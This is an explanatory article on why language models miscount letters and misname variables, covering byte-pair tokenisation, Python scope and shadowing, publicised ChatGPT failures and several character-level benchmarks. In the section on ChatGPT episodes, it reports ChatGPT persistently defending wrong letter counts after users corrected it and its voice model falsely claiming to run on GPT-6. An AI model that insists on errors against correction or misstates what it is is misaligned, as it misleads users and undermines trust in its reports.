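# Brittle errors of language models in generated code and letter-level tasks

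## How models read text and how programs look up names

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing and source code, and people use it to answer questions, translate documents and write software. Models that can write a working program also make mistakes on much simpler tasks, such as miscounting the letters in a word or giving a variable the name of a function that the program still needs later. These are brittle failures, meaning errors on easy tasks, or errors that appear after a change that should not matter, in a model that handles harder tasks of the same kind. For example, a user's bug report to OpenAI, *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, shows ChatGPT counting two r's in a word that has three.

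Users can deal with an error they know about in two broad ways. They can write a prompt-level rule, which is an instruction in the system prompt (the standing text that comes before a conversation) or in a project file that tells the model how to avoid the error, such as "Do not name a variable after a Python built-in function". They can also add a verification step, which checks an answer before anyone accepts it. In a simple example from legoktm's *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), the model writes a short Python program to count the letters, and the computer runs it.

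Behind the errors lie two mechanisms, one in the model and one in the programming language.

### Byte-pair encoding

A language model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. A token is often a whole word or only part of one.

If the list consisted of whole words, it could never be complete, because new words keep appearing, as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents*. A list of single bytes, the units in which a computer stores text, would be complete with only 256 entries. But a plain English letter takes up one byte, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so text in single bytes uses up that allowance quickly. The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding, which Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*. It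 starts from small units, then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text and makes that pair a new token. Karpathy and Turgutlu use the string aaabdaaabac as their worked example.

| Merge | String afterwards | Length in tokens | Size of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | aaabdaaabac | 11 | 4 |
| aa becomes Z | ZabdZabac | 9 | 5 |
| ab becomes Y | ZYdZYac | 7 | 6 |
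| ZY becomes X | XdXac | 5 | 7 |

(At the second merge the pair Za is exactly as common as ab. The example simply takes ab.)

The tokeniser keeps its list of merges and applies them, oldest first, to any new text. The number of tokens in a string is a poor guide to the number of letters in it. With the three merges above, the string aaab becomes the single token X, while the shorter string aab becomes two tokens, Z and b, because no merge joins that pair.

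Real tokenisers perform tens of thousands of merges. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Barolo puts the usual size at 50,000 to 200,000. Developers train the tokeniser separately, before the model, on its own sample of text. If that sample contains a lot of Japanese or Python, more Japanese or Python strings get their own tokens.

GPT-2's developers noticed that the plain algorithm used vocabulary entries on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred merges between letters and punctuation. The same rules keep a space together with the word after it. Later tokenisers mostly do the same, and OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives " is", with the space in front, as the typical form. A word in mid-sentence and the same word at the start of a text are therefore different strings to the tokeniser, which may split them differently. *The difference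 between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) shows that token number 1917 in the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stands for " world", including the space. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) gives the example of " signature", which is one token with the space but splits into "sign" and "ature" without it.

### The tokens in "strawberry"

OpenAI's cl100k_base, the tokeniser of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives these as the sequence 496, 675, 15717, according to both legoktm and *Why ChatGPT Can't Count How Many Rs in Strawberry* (Liang, 2024). People easily guess such boundaries wrongly from how a word looks. In *strawberry tokenisation*, Spicker (2025) originally listed two tokens, "straw" and "berry", and corrected this to three in December 2025.

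A space before a word can change how at least one OpenAI tokeniser splits it. GPT-4o uses a later tokeniser, o200k_base. The LessWrong forum post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* lists the token numbers GPT-4o receives for the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" In that list, "strawberry" and the space before it form a single token, 101830. According to a comment on the post, the word takes three tokens without the space, and four in capitals with the space. The three are probably "st", "raw" and "berry", the split that Dataconomy's *GPT 5.2 still counts two rs in strawberry* (2025) took from OpenAI's public tokeniser tool. So, at least for GPT-4o, the familiar three-token split does not apply to the question as people usually type it.

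That single token belongs to o200k_base. The vocabulary of cl100k_base is different and needs a separate test. With OpenAI's tiktoken library, `tiktoken.get_encoding("cl100k_base").encode(" strawberry")` returns a list of numbers, and a list of length one means a single token.

Inside the model, each number selects a row in a table. The row is a vector, a long list of values adjusted during training, and tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The model does not receive the letters b, e, r and y along with token 15717. Any information it has about a token's letters comes from patterns in its training text, and people disagree about how much this explains the trouble with counting letters.

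### Writing one token at a time

Output uses the same vocabulary as input. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product of these single steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where p(t₂ | t₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. The software may always pick the most probable token, a method that engineers call greedy decoding, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

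The product has no term for whether a statement is true or a program runs, so correctness affects it only to the extent that training has made correct continuations more probable than incorrect ones. Training usually does this, or models could not write working code at all, but a continuation can also be probable merely because it is common. Barolo notes that models sample frequent tokens more readily and links this to invented references, which look like real citations but correspond to no publication.

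The same thing can happen with a name in code. Python programmers nearly always import the numerical library NumPy under the short name `np`. Suppose one file imports it as `num` instead. Later in that file, the correct way to create an array is `num.array`, but `np.array` is far more common in public code. If a model gave `np` a probability of 0.5 and `num` a probability of 0.4 (both figures are invented), it would write `np` every time under greedy decoding, and the program would stop with an error because `np` is undefined. With random sampling, `np` would still appear in about half of the attempts.

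But the probabilities depend on all the preceding text as well as general frequency, so the line `import numpy as num` makes `num` more likely, often by enough to prevent the error. The error occurs only when the pattern learned in training outweighs the evidence in the file.

### Grammar against frequency

A computer also has to cut source code into units before it can run it. Programmers call this lexing, and the compiler or interpreter (the program that turns source code into action) does it first. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, contrast its units with those of a language model. The grammar of the programming language fixes the compiler's tokens. In `x+1` there are always three: an identifier, which is a name that the programmer has given to something, then an operator, then a literal number. Writing `x + 1` instead leaves the three exactly as they were. (Python does attach meaning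 to the spaces at the start of a line, which show what belongs to what, but spaces between units within a line are mostly free.)

A language model's tokens are based on how often sequences of characters occur, so they do not always match a compiler's tokens. In an example from Li and colleagues, a tokeniser splits `.factorial` into ".factor" and "ial", so the first token joins the dot to part of the name. Adding a space after the dot, which the grammar ignores, produces "." and " factorial", which match the compiler's tokens. Numbers can also be split. GPT-2's tokeniser has one token for 127 but needs two for 677, while a compiler reads each number as a single literal.

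Tokenisers also differ from one another. In OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-3 tokeniser splits the string "2 + 2 = 4" into five tokens, the same number that a grammar would give, whereas cl100k_base produces seven because it makes the space before a digit a separate token. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Llama 4, two generations of Meta's models, share less than half of their vocabulary. An explanation that relies on one tokeniser's awkward split may therefore not apply to another model.

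A model can still read a program split up this way, because no part of a name is lost when it is split in two, and later layers of the model combine information from neighbouring tokens. But the model has to learn from examples how to tell where one name ends and the next symbol begins, whereas the compiler follows fixed rules.

### How Python finds a name

Lexing determines what kind of unit a word is. In Python, `return` is a reserved keyword, so using it as a variable name causes an immediate error. `len` is an ordinary identifier that refers to a built-in function, meaning one that Python supplies without an import. The function gives the length of a list or a text, but the grammar allows a programmer to reuse its name for something else.

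What an identifier refers to depends on where it appears in the program. The Python documentation's *Execution model* sets out the rules. Binding makes a name refer to an object. Constructions that bind names include assignments such as `n = 5`, function and class definitions, imports, `for` loop variables, and function parameters. Each binding has a scope, the part of the program in which it holds. To find the meaning of a name inside a function, Python searches the function's own names (local scope), then those of any function around it (enclosing scope), then the names at the top level of the file (global scope), and finally the built-in names, stopping at the first match.

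```python
max = 10

def outer():
    max = 20
    def inner():
        return max
    return inner()
```

A call to `outer()` gives 20 because `inner` doesn't define `max` and the function around it does. Without the line `max = 20`, the result is 10. Without `max = 10` as well, `inner` returns the built-in function `max`, which normally picks the largest of several values.

Python looks up built-in names last, so another binding of the same name hides the built-in in that part of the program. Programmers call this shadowing. After `list = [3, 1, 2]` at the top of a file, the call `list("abc")` fails with the message that a list object is not callable. The built-in is still available through Python's `builtins` module, and `del list` removes the new binding so that `list` refers to the built-in again. Class bodies are an exception. If a class defines a method called `sum`, a plain `sum` inside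 the class's other methods still refers to the built-in.

Python looks up a name when the line that uses it runs, so shadowing that name at the top level can break code earlier in the file.

```python
def size(rows):
    return len(rows)

size([1, 2])    # 2
len = 5
size([1, 2])    # TypeError
```

The function `size` is the same in both calls, but between them the global name `len` was reassigned to the number 5. For this reason, *redefined-builtin / W0622*, Pylint's page on its warning about overridden built-ins, advises against shadowing them at global scope. Pylint is a linter, a program that reports suspicious code without running it. The page considers shadowing inside a function acceptable because the effect stays inside the function.

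Local shadowing can also cause errors. If a function binds a name anywhere in its body, Python treats the name as local throughout that body, even on lines before the binding.

```python
def report(rows):
    n = len(rows)    # UnboundLocalError
    len = n * 2
    return len
```

The first line of the body would be correct in almost any other function. It fails here because the next line assigns to `len`, which makes `len` a local name throughout the function, and that name has no value yet when the first line calls it. A person who spots the clash can go back and rename the variable. A model that writes the function from top to bottom has already written `len(rows)` when it names the doubled value, so unless it revises its code, choosing a different name is its last chance to avoid the error.

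## Counting the letters in a word

The best-known error of this kind is answering "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". By 2024 the question was a standing joke about ChatGPT, and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reports that the chatbot often kept defending its answer after users corrected it.

In September of that year OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which was trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The project's internal name had been Strawberry, which looked like a reference to the question. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, denied this in a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog. He said the team had picked a random word and that, as far as they knew, the match was "a complete coincidence".

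### From GPT-5.2 to ChatGPT's voice mode

The error persisted through several generations of models. In December 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Gülen (2025) reported in *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* that ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry". It also counted two in "raspberry", which has three. The same version correctly counted every letter of "Mississippi" and reversed "lollipop". In January 2026, Çıtak, writing for TechBriefly, still called the strawberry error an "emblematic flaw" of GPT-5.2.

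Gülen explains the error by saying that the model splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry" and counts the two tokens that contain an r. But GPT-4o's tokeniser makes the word a single token when it follows a space, and by the same reasoning the model would then answer one. Gülen also found that Perplexity, Claude, Grok, Gemini, Qwen and Copilot all answered three, and attributes this to their different tokenisers, even for assistants that run on OpenAI's models. But an OpenAI model can only process the tokens it was trained on, so the difference must have another cause for those assistants.

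On 28 April 2026 the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three r's, and one posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT counted only one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5, OpenAI's current model at the time, counted three r's in "strawberry" but two in "cranberry". 9to5Google repeatedly got an answer of one for "cranberry".

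The post also claimed that ChatGPT could now correctly answer another question users had been asking it, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It had often recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. ChatGPT answered correctly in 9to5Google's test but still recommended walking in TechRadar's test on the same day.

Shrivastava reports in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words* that Google had similar trouble a month later. AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, gave counts of two p's in "Google" and one r in "poop". Google replied that counting within words was a known challenge for language models and that it was working on the problem.

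On 13 September 2026, a content creator called Husk posted a clip in which he asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". The correct answer is four. ChatGPT answers three, spells the word correctly letter by letter, and says three again. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that it kept giving that answer through several rounds of correction.

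The voice also wrongly said that it ran on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the model in the clip was GPT-Live-1, an older model that conducts spoken conversations and can pass a question to a stronger one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* explains that it does this when a question needs a web search, reasoning or a longer series of actions. When GPT-Live-1 launched in July 2026, the stronger model was GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, published three days before the clip, also describes a model that can delegate "deeper reasoning".

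In the clip, GPT-Live-1 did not delegate, and the employee did not explain why. When Husk asked why a user's objections would not make the model delegate, the employee said only that this was a "good point". A plausible reason is that GPT-Live-1 itself selects which questions to delegate, and a question about a nine-letter word resembles the easy ones it answers alone. Even delegating might not have been enough. Users can choose between three reasoning levels, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI GPT-Live Brings Search Into ChatGPT Voice* reports that Medium and High use GPT-5.5 Thinking, while Instant uses the faster GPT-5.5 Instant.

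The voice had already spelled "seventeen" aloud, so not knowing the spelling cannot explain why it kept saying "three". A better explanation may be that it said "three" first, and each repetition probably made the next more likely.

### Was the strawberry answer a patch?

TechRadar and 9to5Google both raised the suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer, supplying the correct reply to this one question without improving how ChatGPT counts. The main evidence is the contrast with "cranberry". "Strawberry" and "cranberry" both have one r near the start and two in "berry", so a general method that works for one should work for the other. OpenAI also singled out in its announcement the exact question that had embarrassed it.

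But a model can learn the answer for one word without a patch. By April 2026, people had been writing about the error for about two years, and many web pages stated that "strawberry" has three r's. A model trained on those pages can learn this the same way it learns the capital of France. Far fewer pages give the number for "cranberry". When TechRadar put the car wash question to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok answered correctly and added that the question "has become a popular test". So Grok had information about the question's popularity, either from its training text or from a search.

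OpenAI may also have trained its models on letter counting in general, with uneven results. GPT-5.2's results were already uneven, since it counted correctly for "Mississippi" but failed on "strawberry" and "raspberry".

Chance could also explain part of the pattern. Each outlet tried each question only once or a few times, and the results disagreed. ChatGPT answered that "cranberry" has one r in one test and two in another, and it gave opposite advice on the car wash question. With random sampling and more than one model behind ChatGPT, two people asking the same question on the same day may get different answers. The car wash result is also slight evidence against hard-coding, because a canned reply should not fail on the question it was written for, unless it depends on the exact wording or had not yet reached every user.

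Two simple experiments would narrow this down. The first is to ask how many r's are in "strrawberry", which has four. If the model still answers three, it is probably repeating a memorised number. The second is to ask the same model the original question through OpenAI's programming interface, which bypasses the ChatGPT app. The model would still answer correctly if it had learned to do so in training, but not if the fix was in the app. Until someone runs such tests, the evidence shows only that the success with "strawberry" did not extend to "cranberry".

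### Single answers and error rates

None of these episodes gives an error rate. Husk makes videos of ChatGPT going wrong (Sandlin, 2026, *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*), and people have little reason to share a clip in which the count is right. ChatGPT also has many users. More than 150 million people a week talk to it with features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, as reported by Search Engine Journal. If each of them asked one letter question a week, and the model failed once in a million times (an invented rate), there would still be 150 wrong answers a week to post.

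To measure an error rate, researchers need a fixed set of words and a record of every answer, right or wrong. CharBench, a benchmark by Uzan and Pinter, provides this for letter counts. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) covers related tasks, including counting the total number of letters in a string. It tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 2 to 32 billion parameters in size. Half of the strings were English words and half were random letters.

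Larger models did much better. With four worked examples in the prompt, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave the right length for 69.8% of strings at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion. The models did far worse at copying out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of several hundred words. The best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded in 6.75% of cases. Larni and colleagues tested no closed models, so these rates do not apply to the models behind ChatGPT.

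### Ten practical tasks

Few people need a chatbot to count the letters in a word, so it is easy to dismiss the error as harmless. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SUBTOKENTEST*, responded in January 2026 with ten tasks that have some practical use and depend on single characters inside tokens. The tasks need little other reasoning, so a wrong answer usually means that the model misread or misplaced a character. They fall into four domains:

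- Sequence transformation covers typing logs, ciphers and biological sequences. A model writes out a word as it appears key by key, or works out the final text from a log that includes backspaces. It also translates to and from Morse code and Caesar ciphers, and rewrites DNA, RNA and protein sequences by fixed rules.
- Text canonicalisation covers restoring text in which lookalike symbols have replaced letters, and masking some of the digits in phone, card and identity numbers.
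- Structured data covers drawing tables with aligned columns and reading tree diagrams made of numbers and slashes.
- Two-dimensional patterns cover reading maps from simple computer games, finding the winner on a board of Gomoku (a five-in-a-row game), and listing the differences between two RSA fingerprints, which are small pictures made of symbols that help people compare encryption keys.

The nine models answered 1,700 test items. GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen-2.5 answer without a separate reasoning phase. The reasoning models were GPT-5, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller Qwen-based models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Hou and colleagues ran o4-mini twice, with a low and a high reasoning budget. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers, except in two rows. The row for tables shows the share with correct alignment, and the row for RSA fingerprints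 shows the F1 score times 100, which falls both when a model misses a difference and when it reports one that does not exist.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | Best of four Qwen-based models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing log, writing | 86 | 95 | 90 | 99 | 95 | 96 | 42 |
| Typing log, reading | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 | 0 |
| Ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 14 | 38 | 0 |
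| Biological sequences | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 | 86 | 98 | 2 |
| Lookalike symbols | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 | 20 | 47 | 12 |
| Masking digits | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 | 86 | 88 | 8 |
| Tables, alignment | 41 | 24 | 21 | 36 | 34 | 59 | 57 |
| Trees, structure | 78 | 95 | 43 | 96 | 83 | 95 | 32 |
| Trees, path | 93 | 99 | 27 | 97 | 72 | 90 | 31 |
| Map, Sokoban | 79 | 99 | 48 | 98 | 74 | 89 | 69 |
| Map, FrozenLake | 93 | 99 | 59 | 99 | 79 | 87 | 80 |
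| Gomoku, rows and columns | 53 | 93 | 36 | 97 | 77 | 97 | 43 |
| Gomoku, diagonals | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 | 42 | 97 | 35 |
| RSA fingerprints | 7 | 97 | 4 | 98 | 58 | 95 | 1 |

The clearest gap is in reading a typing log. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 got none of the logs right, while GPT-5 got all of them. On the two typing tasks together, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 20 tokens per answer, GPT-5 about 1,000 and DeepSeek-R1 about 2,100. The reasoning models use much of this text to split tokens into separate characters, which they can then handle one at a time. (A system prompt can ask for the same spelling-out.)

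Hou and colleagues conclude that large reasoning models consistently beat their non-reasoning counterparts, but tables are an exception. DeepSeek-R1 aligned fewer tables than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 filled in 66% of the cells correctly, compared with 95% for GPT-4. The 57% in the last column is also less impressive than it looks, because the smaller of DeepSeek's two Qwen-based models, which achieved it, got only 21% of the cell contents right.

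Under exact scoring, a single wrong character makes a long answer count as a failure. GPT-5 solved only 40% of the ciphers, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, so many of the failed answers must have had only a few wrong characters in a long passage.

One part of the FrozenLake task resembles counting the r's in a word, because the model has to say how often a given symbol appears on the map. GPT-5 and both large DeepSeek models were always right, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the smallest Qwen-2.5 model 65%. These scores are all multiples of five, which suggests that the test had only about twenty questions. DeepSeek-V3's result shows that a model can sometimes count symbols correctly without a separate reasoning phase.

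### How longer reasoning affects letter tasks

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are more than two years apart and differ in much besides reasoning. The two runs of o4-mini are a better comparison because only the budget changed. On Gomoku diagonals, the high budget raised the score from 42% to 97% and the average answer length from about 2,300 tokens to about 15,300. On RSA fingerprints, the benefit grew with the number of differences between the two pictures. With three differences, the low-budget run scored 0.78 and the high-budget run 0.96. With nine, the low-budget run scored 0.45 and the high-budget run 0.95.

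On other tasks the extra tokens helped very little. Masking digits took four times as many tokens, and the score rose by only two points. Hou and colleagues see this as a sign of overthinking, though the low-budget run had also left less room for improvement than on most other tasks. They give a clearer example from DeepSeek-R1, which repeated itself for more than 12,000 tokens while splitting up a simple row of a Gomoku board.

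Too much reasoning can also lower the score. Hou and colleagues made the smaller of DeepSeek's two Qwen-based models, with 7 billion parameters, reason for an exact number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384, before rewriting a biological sequence. The software added the word "Wait" if the model began to stop early and cut it off if it ran over. The answers improved up to about 2,048 tokens and then became clearly worse. In the longer runs, the model went back over its work and introduced new mistakes.

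This curve comes from one small model on one task, and that model got no biological sequence exactly right in the main test. The added "Wait" may also cause some of the damage, because it prompts the model to reconsider an answer it was about to give. The result is therefore weak evidence about large models that stop on their own. The main test supports the result for small models, since this 7-billion-parameter model scored below the ordinary Qwen-2.5 of the same size on most tasks.

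Results for newer models are also mixed. Larni and colleagues tested two models from 2026, Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B, with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemma on the four easiest tasks, where scores were already high. For Qwen, its effect on recognising palindromes, which read the same in both directions, depended on the prompt.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on |
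|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the loss came entirely from the model rejecting real palindromes. It recognised 91% of real palindromes with reasoning off and 77% with reasoning on. Larni and colleagues caution that turning reasoning on also changes the prompt's format and the output's length, so the reasoning text may not be the only cause.

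These experiments suggest that reasoning helps most when a task has many characters to keep track of and the model can split tokens reliably. When the model already answers well directly, or makes mistakes as it spells, writing more text gives it more chances to go wrong.

### What the hidden states contain

A model may miscount the letters in a word because it does not represent them internally, or because it represents them but fails to use them. Hou and colleagues looked for these representations in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, a model holds a vector for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the hidden state of a string's last token how often each character occurs in the whole string.

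They used a list of 39,831 English words and three altered versions of it: one with lookalike symbols in place of most letters, one with random letters, and one with random symbols such as # and %. As a control, they also trained probes on hidden states shuffled between strings. The real probes scored much higher on all four lists than the control probes, which had an F1 of about 0.16. Their scores were low at the input, where the last token carries no information about the tokens before it, and rose sharply within the first two or three layers. The real probes scored highest on normal words and random symbols, lower on words with lookalikes, and lowest on random letters.

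So the model encodes information about a word's characters early on. But beating the shuffled control doesn't show that this information is a count. A long word is more likely than a short one to contain two e's, for example, so a probe that detected only word length would also beat the control.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, used a stricter comparison on 16 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first measured how well simple facts about a word, such as its length or the set of letters in it, predicted each answer. They then counted only a probe's improvement over that baseline. On counting tasks, the probes did better than the baseline only after the researchers chose examples where these simple facts no longer helped.

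They also separated what a model stores with a word from what it adds when asked about the word. They applied one probe to the word's own tokens in a neutral sentence, such as one stating that the word "cat" appears in it. They applied another to the last token of a question about the word, just before the model answers. In all 16 models, the word's own tokens encoded its first, last and most frequent letters. For the last letter, about 70% of this signal was already in the token's row of the input table, before any layer had processed it.

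The results for word length were different. A word's own tokens held almost no information about its length beyond what its set of letters already reveals. But when the prompt asked for the length and included three examples, the probe at the answer position scored 38 percentage points above the shortcuts. The models seem to compute the length when a task requires it.

The question also added information about individual letters, mostly in the later layers, and more of it in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the probe for the last letter scored 31 points above the shortcuts at the word itself but only 26 at the answer position. In Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the score rose from 34 points at the word to 43 at the answer position. A linear probe shows only what a simple classifier can read from a hidden state, and the model may not use the same information.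 Still, in the smallest model, some of the spelling information in the word's tokens seems to be lost, or at least harder to read, by the answer position.

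## How far tokenisation explains spelling errors

The usual explanation for a wrong letter count is that the model receives token numbers instead of letters. As Conde, Martínez and colleagues point out in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), a model that receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" can count the r's only if it has learned that these tokens contain one, zero and two. The probes of hidden states show that models have some information about spelling, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. But that information may be incomplete, or the grouping of letters into tokens may make it hard to use.

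Low scores on letter tasks are not enough to establish how far tokenisation explains spelling errors. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on ten kinds of fine-grained task in English, Chinese and Korean. People averaged 89.2%, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results on tasks about the internal structure of words and characters to "tokenizer blindness". But nearly all the models also scored close to zero on a task that requires no spelling, in which they had to rearrange a sequence so that no item stayed next to an original neighbour. On that task, o3 scored 31.6%. A better test is to compare different ways of splitting text into tokens and see whether the errors change.

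### Which words models get wrong

In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) looked for a link between how a tokeniser splits a word and how likely models are to answer questions about its characters correctly. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a general collection of text, balanced by length. Two counting questions asked how often a given character appears and how many different characters the string contains. Two position questions asked where a given character first and last appears. The prompt told the models to answer with the number alone, so they could not spell the word out first.

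| Model | Count one character | Count different characters | Find first | Find last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
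| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. (Uzan and Pinter chose models with public tokenisers, so the newest closed models are missing.)

They then correlated the correctness of each answer with properties of the word and its tokens. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. When models counted one character, correctness had an average correlation of only −0.05 with the number of tokens in the word and −0.14 with the average token length. It correlated more strongly with word length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). So a word with four s's tends to be harder than a word with one, and the number of tokens matters much less. According to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Fu and colleagues similarly concluded that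 models miscount letters because they have trouble keeping track of repeats.

Different models also had few errors in common on this task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini share a tokeniser, so they should have failed on many of the same words if awkward splits caused most of the errors.

On position questions, by contrast, the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.25 for the first appearance and −0.26 for the last. The pattern is weaker across all seven models. For first appearances, the letter's position had an average correlation of −0.31, and the length of its token −0.23. Still, long tokens could plausibly do more harm on position questions than on counting questions. To count the r's in a word, a model needs only the number of r's in each token, but to find the position of one, it also needs the order of the letters inside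 that token and the length of every token before it.

But CharBench compares ordinary token splits with one another. Even if the model would do much better with one token per letter, these correlations could easily fail to show it.

### Putting each letter in its own token

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tried to create that condition. They generated random strings of two letters, such as a and b, and asked GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet how often one of the letters occurred. They could not change the tokenisers of these closed models, so they changed the text instead:

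- In a plain string such as `abba`, the tokeniser usually merges two to four letters into one token.
- With spaces or commas, as in `a b b a` or `a, b, b, a`, the letters end up in different tokens, but a letter often shares its token with a space.
- With quotation marks and commas, as in `"a", "b", "b", "a"`, each letter gets a token to itself.

The table shows how often GPT-4o mini correctly counted the b's in a string, based on 1,000 strings of each length. The columns marked "steps" show the results when the prompt included an instruction to write down a running count.

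| Format | 10–20 letters | 10–20, steps | 20–30 letters | 20–30, steps | 30–40 letters | 30–40, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.2% | 47.7% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Spaces | 45.9% | 63.7% | 17.6% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 18.6% |
| Commas | 63.6% | 69.3% | 32.8% | 56.1% | 13.9% | 42.3% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 58.3% | 96.5% | 30.2% | 90.0% | 12.6% | 70.8% |

For strings of 20 to 30 letters, changing the format raised accuracy from 9.4% to 90.0% when the model wrote out its steps. The paper's claim that tokenisation can lower accuracy by up to 80 percentage points is based on this result.

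Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to how a transformer counts. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can update an internal count only a limited number of times before it answers. Writing the count down removes this limit, because each number the model writes becomes input for the next step. But if a step covers the token "abaa" and the model has no reliable information about how many a's that token contains, the count becomes wrong at that step and later steps carry the error forward. For plain strings of more than 20 letters, writing out the steps made GPT-4o mini less accurate. In a sample of its errors on long plain strings, every wrong answer was too low, as one would expect if the model overlooked letters inside tokens.

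Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on plain strings. When it wrote out its steps, it counted the b's correctly in 54.4% of the longest strings, and adding commas raised this to 94.2%. Adding quotation marks gave only 89.8%, perhaps because the extra tokens made the written steps too long.

Grouping letters into tokens cannot explain all the errors in this experiment. With spaces or punctuation between the letters, GPT-4o mini counted rare letters more accurately than common ones. In strings of 80 to 100 letters with quotation marks, it was right 61.6% of the time for z and 51.9% for e, although both letters had their own tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that common letters carry more associations from training (a is also a word), which interfere with counting.

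### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the strings each study tested. A model can learn the number of r's in "berry" from training text, because people sometimes spell words out and write about rhymes and misspellings. It has far less chance to learn the number of a's in a random string like "abaa". CharBench used strings of at most 10 characters from real text, while Zhang and colleagues used random strings of at least 10.

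The instructions also differed, as CharBench required a bare number. In the other experiment, the format mattered much less when the model didn't write out its steps, and accuracy on the longest strings ranged only from 3.8% to 13.9% across formats. Separating the letters helped more with short strings, where commas almost doubled accuracy, but the 80-point gain appeared only when the model wrote a running count.

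Uzan and Pinter also object to inserting characters, because it lengthens the input and makes it unlike the text that models were trained on. Those changes should usually lower accuracy, so they can't easily explain an increase. But a string with commas also looks like a list, and models may have had more training in going through lists item by item, which could account for some of the improvement.

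Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, avoided the problem by leaving the text unchanged. A tokeniser always splits a given word the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows other splits. For example, "cat" can be one token or the three tokens c, a and t. The researchers passed these unusual splits directly to open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received single letters instead of normal tokens, its accuracy at counting the most common letter in a string of 5 to 10 characters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%.

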